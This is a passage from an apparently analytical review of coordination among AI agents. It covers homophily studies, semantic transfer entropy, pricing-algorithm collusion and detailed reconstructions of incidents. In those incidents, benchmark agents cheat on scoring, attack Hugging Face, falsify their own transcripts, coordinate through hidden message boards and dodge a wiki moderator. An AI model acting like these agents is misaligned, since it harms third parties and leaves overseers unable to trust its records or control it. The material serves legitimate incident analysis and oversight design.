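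Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, tried to separate influence from the choice of similar neighbours, using data from Chirper.ai, a site like X on which all the users are AI agents. People write a short description of an agent, and the platform runs it. They studied 20,080 English-language agents from May 2023 to April 2024, with 1.56 million posts and about 825,000 follower links.

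OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the language in each week of an agent's posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). When tested on posts by 1,000 people, the method identified the author's gender 84% of the time. The agents' scores varied from week to week, but agents followed others with similar scores more often than in randomly rewired networks where every agent kept the same number of links.

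Fadaei and colleagues studied the choice of neighbours by modelling which new links appeared each week. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score reduced the odds of a new link by 17.5%. The effect then disappeared, reversed slightly between weeks 17 and 32, and returned towards the end of the year.

To study influence, they used a panel regression, which follows the same agents over time:

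$$X_{i,t}-X_{i,t-1} = \varphi X_{i,t-1} + \gamma\,\bar X_{N(i),t-1} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

X is agent i's score in week t, and X̄ is the previous week's average score among the accounts the agent follows. α allows for lasting differences between agents, τ allows for anything that affects all agents in the same week, and ε is the remaining error. If γ is positive, agents move towards the accounts they follow. γ was close to zero early in the year and clearly positive between weeks 33 and 48.

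The regression does not remove every common cause. Chirper ran its agents on a pool of different models. Suppose the platform updates one of these models, and the new version gradually starts to write more emotionally. If agents on that model tend to follow one another, an agent's score will rise after its neighbours' scores have risen, even though none of them influenced the others. The term α can't absorb this because the style changes over time, and τ can't because agents on other models are unaffected.

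Fadaei and colleagues also used instruments, and the estimates were again positive between weeks 33 and 48. An instrument here must affect the agent only through what its neighbours write, and studies of human networks often use the neighbours' own neighbours as instruments. If Ann follows Ben and Ben follows Cat, then Cat may affect Ann only through Ben. This reasoning fails if Ann, Ben and Cat are agents that share a model, because one update changes all three. Earlier scores have the same problem if an update's effects last several weeks.

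An instrument based on other agents' language is therefore credible only if those agents run on different models from the agent in question, or if the analyst can adjust for each agent's model in each week. The study's information about models is too poor for that. It says that the platform mainly used Claude 3.7 during the period, but Anthropic did not release that model until 2025. It also reports a switch from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023, close to when agents stopped preferring neighbours with similar scores. A better instrument would be a random event that affects only the neighbours, such as a fault that stops some of them from posting.

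The choice of similar neighbours may not have much to do with gender either. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 20 to an agent that wrote excitedly about extreme sports. If agents that like extreme sports follow each other because of their shared interest, they will also appear to prefer accounts of the same gender. Chirper also gave each agent a short list of accounts it could follow, so some of the pattern could come from how Chirper made those lists.

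### Predicting one speaker from another

The text of a conversation contains much more detail than a weekly score. Goodall and colleagues' version of transfer entropy for conversations, which they introduced in June 2026 as semantic transfer entropy, uses that detail. In its simplest form, it is the average gain in bits per word when a language model that predicts speaker Y's words from Y's own earlier messages can also read X's:

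$$T_{X\to Y} = \Big\langle \log_2 q(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x_{<t}) - \log_2 q(y_t\mid y_{<t}) \Big\rangle$$

Here q is the probability the language model assigns to Y's next word. If the probability of "refund" is 1/64 given Y's messages alone and 1/8 given both X's and Y's messages, the gain for that word is 3 bits.

Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on human dialogue, where the speakers usually hear each other and respond. In agent logs, a shared document can inflate the measure, just as the delayed feed inflated ordinary transfer entropy. If X and Y both summarise a report about a factory fire and X finishes a minute earlier, X's summary makes Y's much easier to predict, even if Y never saw X's summary. Shared weights can also inflate the measure, because X and Y probably tend to use the same phrases.

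The measure can also be too low. If the same model runs the agents and makes the predictions, it may already predict Y's words well from Y's messages alone. X's messages would then add little to the prediction, even if Y relies on them.

An analyst who has the shared report can include it in both predictions, or make the earlier comparison with a third agent that has the same model and documents as X but no channel to Y. Neither check is possible on Moltbook, because the record doesn't show which model an agent uses or what it has read.

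### Pricing software in real markets

Economists have looked for influence between pricing programs for longer than researchers have looked for it between agents on social platforms, and they often have better data on what happened. The classic study is by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues, who first circulated it in 2020 and published it in 2024. It covers German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available around 2017. The stations have to report every price change to a public authority, so there is a nearly complete record of their prices.

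The record did not show which stations used the software, so the economists inferred this from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors. In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9% after adoption at stations with local competitors, but did not rise at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

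If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at stations with no competitors too. The result for pairs also suggests that the increase depended on how two programs responded to each other.

But stations did not adopt the software at random. A station might buy it because the owner expects competition to weaken, and margins would then rise even if the software did nothing. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by a brand's head office as an instrument, reasoning that a national brand does not choose software based on conditions in one small town. This works only if the head office did not change anything else at the same time. If it also told its stations to stop matching discounts, the estimate would include the effect of that order.

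If the instrument is valid, the timing of adoption identifies how much the software raised margins, but not how it did so. The two programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have reacted to competitors so quickly that price cuts became pointless. Both stations may also have bought the same program, which would make its design a common cause. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the programs learning slowly or with managers gradually changing the settings. The forced price cut described earlier would help separate these explanations, but it requires control over one of the stations.

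The dispute over the US rental market centres on competitors using the same supplier. Many large landlords get recommended rents from RealPage's software. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents in buildings with such software rose more than in others when demand was strong and fell more when it was weak. A program that simply reacts well to the market would produce the same pattern, so higher rents in a boom are not enough to show coordination.

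In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to set current rents. RealPage could still train its models on private data that was at least a year old, so landlords would continue to share a model. If rents then fell in buildings that used the software, compared with similar buildings that did not, using competitors' private data to set rents had probably helped keep them high. If rents stayed the same, that use of the data may not have mattered, or the shared model may have been enough to keep rents high without it.

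## Reconstructing coordination from incident records

After a serious incident, investigators can sometimes get private records that outside researchers lack, showing what each agent read, the reasoning it wrote, and what it did next. The most detailed example so far is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they try to establish how agents that should have worked separately came to act together.

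### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they shared a package cache with other agents and could leave messages in it. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

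Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from its own records. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and announced this the next day. The two companies' records also suggested different motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were looking for reference solutions, but in their written reasoning the agents more often expressed an interest in the scoring program.

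### Tracing messages to agents

The investigators had two sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions, reasoning and results. When a message appeared in both sets, the investigators could identify the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it.

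The agents chose their own names on the board, so the investigators weren't sure at first that each name belonged to a single agent. Tracing showed that it usually did. One agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. By July 13, nineteen agents had begun using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

To check how much of the activity the transcripts covered, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 non-file messages and searched for their authors. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, only the agent in 6, and neither in 1. Most of the gaps came from transcripts that had stopped early or lost some activity when an agent's container was reset.

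Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to establish this on its own, because even with 99 successes the true share could be as low as about 95%. The true rate of finding the exact action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

The check had already shown that the investigators' first set of transcripts contained only roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected that set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators had nothing else to work from during their first two visits. OpenAI then searched for every agent on the benchmark whose transcript mentioned the board and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

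The sample measures coverage of messages, not of agents. It could not include an agent that read the board but never posted, although such an agent may have acted on what it read. OpenAI's search should have found these silent readers too, but the sample can't show whether it did.

### Putting actions in order

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example after running a clock command, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, ten steps later, 10:10, they would assign 10:04 to the fourth of those steps.

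The method was tested by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. This was an easy test because known times tend to cluster. The worst estimate, in a stretch with few known times, was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, agents had seen the time directly, and those times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten times were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes.

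Timestamp errors of a few minutes hardly matter when hundreds of agents change what they are doing over several hours, but they do matter when two agents post the same idea a minute apart and an investigator wants to know which had it first. Sometimes the order is certain without a clock. If a transcript shows an agent reading a message and then acting on it, the message must predate the action.

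### Sorting the findings

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. The share was about 20% when one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and it rose rapidly on July 11. The statistical dependence between agents appears more in when they joined than in how many eventually did. Midway through that day, learning that one agent had joined would have made it much more likely that others had too. Once nearly all of them had joined, the same information would have been little help in predicting whether another had.

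The figure also comes from a single incident. The 533 agents were reading the same board, so they do not count as 533 independent observations. Their behaviour doesn't show how often a new group of agents would attack anyone.

The way the agents divided their work is evidence of coordinated action. One agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to hand out assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the run's agent had received an assignment that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With only 30 runs, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. The count may also include agents that received an assignment but did not carry it out.

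A smaller episode shows more clearly how agents adjusted to one another. A team had agreed that only one member, B, would write to a shared file, but the file disappeared and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and uploaded the copy when nobody did. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on writing to the file and only monitor it. Other attempts at coordination failed. In one, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

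The agents also obtained a joint result that none could have reached alone. An agent normally learns nothing about how its work is scored, because its run ends when it submits an answer. Some agents therefore left scripts to report to the board while the scoring program ran. After several failures, one agent succeeded with help from at least half a dozen others, and its script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring. Only agents that were still running could use this information.

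| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack | Statistical dependence | Whether they followed one another |
| 9 of 30 agents received assignments descending from one coordinator | Coordinated action | Whether they did the work |
| D waited for objections before replacing B's file | Coordinated action and influence | How common such behaviour was |
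| Agents learned about scoring from a run that had ended | Coordinated action with a joint result | Whether it helped them cheat |

The agents coordinated, but that does not mean they succeeded. They could already produce the answers their tasks required, but they believed that a program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so much of the agents' joint work on the board was an attempt to overcome an obstacle that did not exist.

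### What the shared model can explain

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They all had similar tasks. Some of the evidence shows that these common causes influenced the agents' behavior.

The board is an example. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the package repository and erased an earlier set of messages. Two days later, agents set up a new message board. About five hours after that, another agent that didn't know about the new board set up the main board by a different method. The tendency to build message boards must have come largely from something the agents shared, such as their weights or training.

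The history of mailboxes shows both a common cause and influence. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox, which no other agent used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the earlier attempt. Later, an agent examined another agent's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would follow this new convention. A count of mailboxes would not show which agents had the idea themselves and which one copied it, so the transcripts are needed.

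OpenAI also chose only transcripts from agents that had used the board, so the dataset has no comparison group of agents that never found it. An agent that searched persistently for ways to cheat was more likely to find the board and probably also more likely to attack Hugging Face. The high rate of joining could partly reflect that persistence.

OpenAI could test this by searching the transcripts of agents that ran on the same model and had impossible tasks but never found the board. If 5% of them had tried to break into Hugging Face on their own, the board would probably account for most of the attack, but it would account for much less if 80% had.

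The investigators could not rerun the main model for counterfactual replay either, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.

### Why influence is still the better explanation

Shared weights explain why agents might have similar ideas, but they do not easily explain the timing of the attack. OpenAI launched the agents in batches on different days. If the agents had reached the idea independently, they should have started the attack at similar stages of their own runs. Instead, hundreds of agents at different stages changed course within a few hours, after one agent posted a working demonstration.

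The transcripts show agents reading about the attack on the board before joining it. Something else that happened on July 11 could still have affected them all at once, but the transcripts contain no sign of this. Some of what the agents read was also too specific for them to have invented independently. If one agent posts a long program in pieces and another reassembles and runs it, a similar way of thinking can't explain the match.

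Direct exchanges between agents provide evidence about particular actions. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, an attempt to manipulate a person into giving access. The first agent then noted the veto in its reasoning and decided not to send the email. It already had doubts and might have dropped the idea anyway, but the record contains the question, the answer and the decision in that order.

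Other agents acted against their own interests after a request. One agent asked a second to try something that might permanently crash the second agent's run. The second agent accepted and announced the test on the board. Its transcript ends just after the test, and it never reported back. An agent concerned only with its own task would have had little reason to take that risk.

The agents' stated reasons are more mixed. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

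| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents therefore seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful, not because somebody told them to. If they learned from the board that the attack was possible, the board still influenced them. But the messages seem mainly to have given agents an opportunity, and many might have attacked without persuasion once they knew how. The reasons are the model's own account of its behaviour, which may be incomplete.

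An accident on July 12 could provide another test. At about 01:30, many agents stopped at once, probably because of an outside process, and by early that day the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped. Activity on the board then fell, but it would have fallen anyway with fewer agents running, so it is more informative to compare the surviving agents' behavior before and after. If those that had been taking assignments from the lost coordinators changed their work more than the others did, that would be evidence that the coordinators had been directing them. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

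### Re-creating the incident with other models

Other researchers have staged similar situations with models they can run. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) placed 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and listed a shared message board in one line of their configuration. Half could not finish their tasks because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. Of these 35 agents, 11 posted requests for their key and all 35 read other agents' posts. OpenAI's research model is therefore not the only model that uses such boards. But the note told the agents that another agent had their key, which made asking for help an obvious step.

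Training may also make agents more willing to listen to one another. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) found that agents contacted other agents much more often when a line in the prompt told them they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this crude evidence, since telling agents about training is not the same as training them. If training did have this effect, the agents could still be influencing one another, because training could explain why they follow requests while the requests explain what they do.

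In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) separated the two more carefully. They gave between 2 and 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz. The answers were random numbers, and each copy had only two of them in its notes. The copies shared a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by typing the exact title of the page it was on. The researchers told the copies not to share answers and did not tell them that the other players were copies.

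The researchers measured how often a copy that lacked an answer gave the right one after reading it on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, the rate was 17% with 2 copies and 56% with 128. Each success involves both a common cause and influence. The copies choose the same page title because they have the same weights and prompt. For one Qwen model, 51% of titles reused the question's wording. The answer is random, so a copy that reports it correctly must almost always have got it from the other copy's page.

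Predictions from behaviour in pairs, which assumed that copies chose titles and decided whether to post independently, matched the results for groups of up to 16 copies to within a median of 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models shared more than predicted. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B were more likely to post their own answers after reading a page with many entries, and a preregistered experiment confirmed that the page caused this. Influence therefore affected whether these copies broke the rule, as well as which answers they gave.

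Tan and colleagues also changed the common cause by mixing two models in one group. The mixed groups shared less than the weighted average of the single-model groups because the two models preferred different titles. Agents in the July incident could list the messages on the board, so they had less need to guess the same titles. The results therefore show how the two mechanisms can combine, but not how much each contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

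### Falsified transcripts and unreliable analysts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so that some recorded commands or results differed from what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They know that their search missed some falsified entries, and more skilful changes would be harder to find. Falsification matters less where a separate record exists. If a transcript shows an agent posting a message and the message is also on the board, an agent would have had to falsify both records.

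A larger source of uncertainty is that AI agents did most of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents also used. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, including a draft graph that left out much of the data. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

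Wijk and colleagues warn that the model's summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". The agents often wrote as if they belonged to an organised team with owners, deadlines and vetoes, and an analyst that took this language at face value would overestimate how much they coordinated. The message counts are less affected because they are based on text patterns. The figures for how many agents joined the attack, and why, depend more on the model's judgement.

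Investigators could estimate the bias with a shuffled baseline. They could replace the messages an agent read with messages from unrelated teams, leave its actions unchanged, and ask the analysis model whether the agent was coordinating with the senders. If the model still reported coordination in 30% of these cases, its findings on the real transcripts would need a large correction.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but it chose the dates, ran the searches and removed some details from the published findings. METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

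### A public wiki with no transcripts

A case made public in September shows how much harder it is to reconstruct coordination without private records. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 public posts by AI agents, most of them on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The agents seemed to be working on timed research questions and used more than 3,700 names. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

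Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting links on the wiki on May 24, and a human moderator started removing them on June 2. After June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

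The posts are good evidence of coordinated action. Agents passed answers to one another, and the backup copies make sense only as an attempt to keep shared information available. The posts also show agents responding to the moderator. The evidence for influence between agents is weaker, because the published logs record saved edits, deletions and similar events, but not who read a page. Without the agents' reasoning or final answers, an investigator can't tell whether an answer posted at 14:00 helped a hundred agents or none.

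Even the evidence for who operated the agents was indirect. The agents described themselves as OpenAI models, and about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies. Willison notes that Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI officials had already known about the incident for weeks.

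It is also unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded earlier agents for using it, so that later versions of the model had already learned to use it. This would be a common cause in the weights. Alternatively, agents could have found it independently by searching for a certain kind of old wiki. We cannot tell from the posts which explanation is right, but OpenAI's training records could help.

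A careful analyst can also misread the public data. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents edited the same pages close together in time more often than expected by chance. The first version of the test appeared to find strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005), but only because the program had already removed every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, so shuffling the agents' names among the edits could not produce a higher count.

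Correcting the error reversed the result: edits close together in time were more likely than chance to come from the same agent. This doesn't contradict the messages. Suppose one agent posts five updates in a minute and another replies once. The five updates form ten pairs by the same agent, while the reply adds only five pairs by different agents. The test would mainly detect the repeated posting, even though the reply is the evidence of contact.

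Reading the posts gave a more useful measure. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33 edits that looked like communication. After examining the agents' vocabulary, which included "relay", "cohort" and numbered rounds, Murtuza found 4,320, or 31.6% of the edits analysed. This count includes edits in which agents appeared to address others, whether or not anybody acted on what they wrote.

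### Records that a deployer needs to keep

Both cases suggest which records a company needs if it wants to distinguish coordination from shared habits after an incident:

| Record | What it helps establish | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of every message, under an identity the system assigns | Whether two posts came from different agents | Agents on both boards chose their own names |
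| Every agent that read the message | Who could have been influenced | The wiki's published logs recorded no readers |
| Time of every action, from a common clock | Which action came first | The METR and Redwood investigators had to estimate times |
| Exact version of the model, prompt and software | Whether agents had a common cause in their set-up | Outsiders had to infer the wiki agents' developer |
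| Documents and other inputs that agents shared | Whether a belief came from a source or from another agent | Public logs could not show what the wiki agents had read elsewhere |

Shared inputs are easy to overlook. The agents got their mistaken belief about how OpenAI would check their work from reading the published ExploitGym paper, but agents also repeated the belief on the board. If 500 agents hold the same false belief, an investigator needs to know whether each one read the paper, the messages, or both.

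The Tampere experiment showed that a log of readers is not enough to establish influence. The company also needs to keep a record of what the agent did afterwards and, if possible, a saved state and a working copy of the model for counterfactual replay. If the model is dangerous, the company can restrict access to it and still allow controlled tests.

Investigators need to be able to match records across files. Murtuza at first could not match any of the wiki's 5,217 recorded deletions to its edits, because page names were written differently in the two files. After correcting the names, Murtuza matched 3,969. A company would avoid this problem by giving every message, page and action a permanent identifier. It should also store its logs where the agents cannot change them, since agents with access to their own records may falsify them for reasons unrelated to the investigation.

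Finally, a company should keep a random sample of transcripts from agents that seem to have had no part in the incident. Investigators usually ask for the records of agents that did something wrong. To find out whether contact with other agents caused the behavior, they also need to know what similar agents did without that contact.
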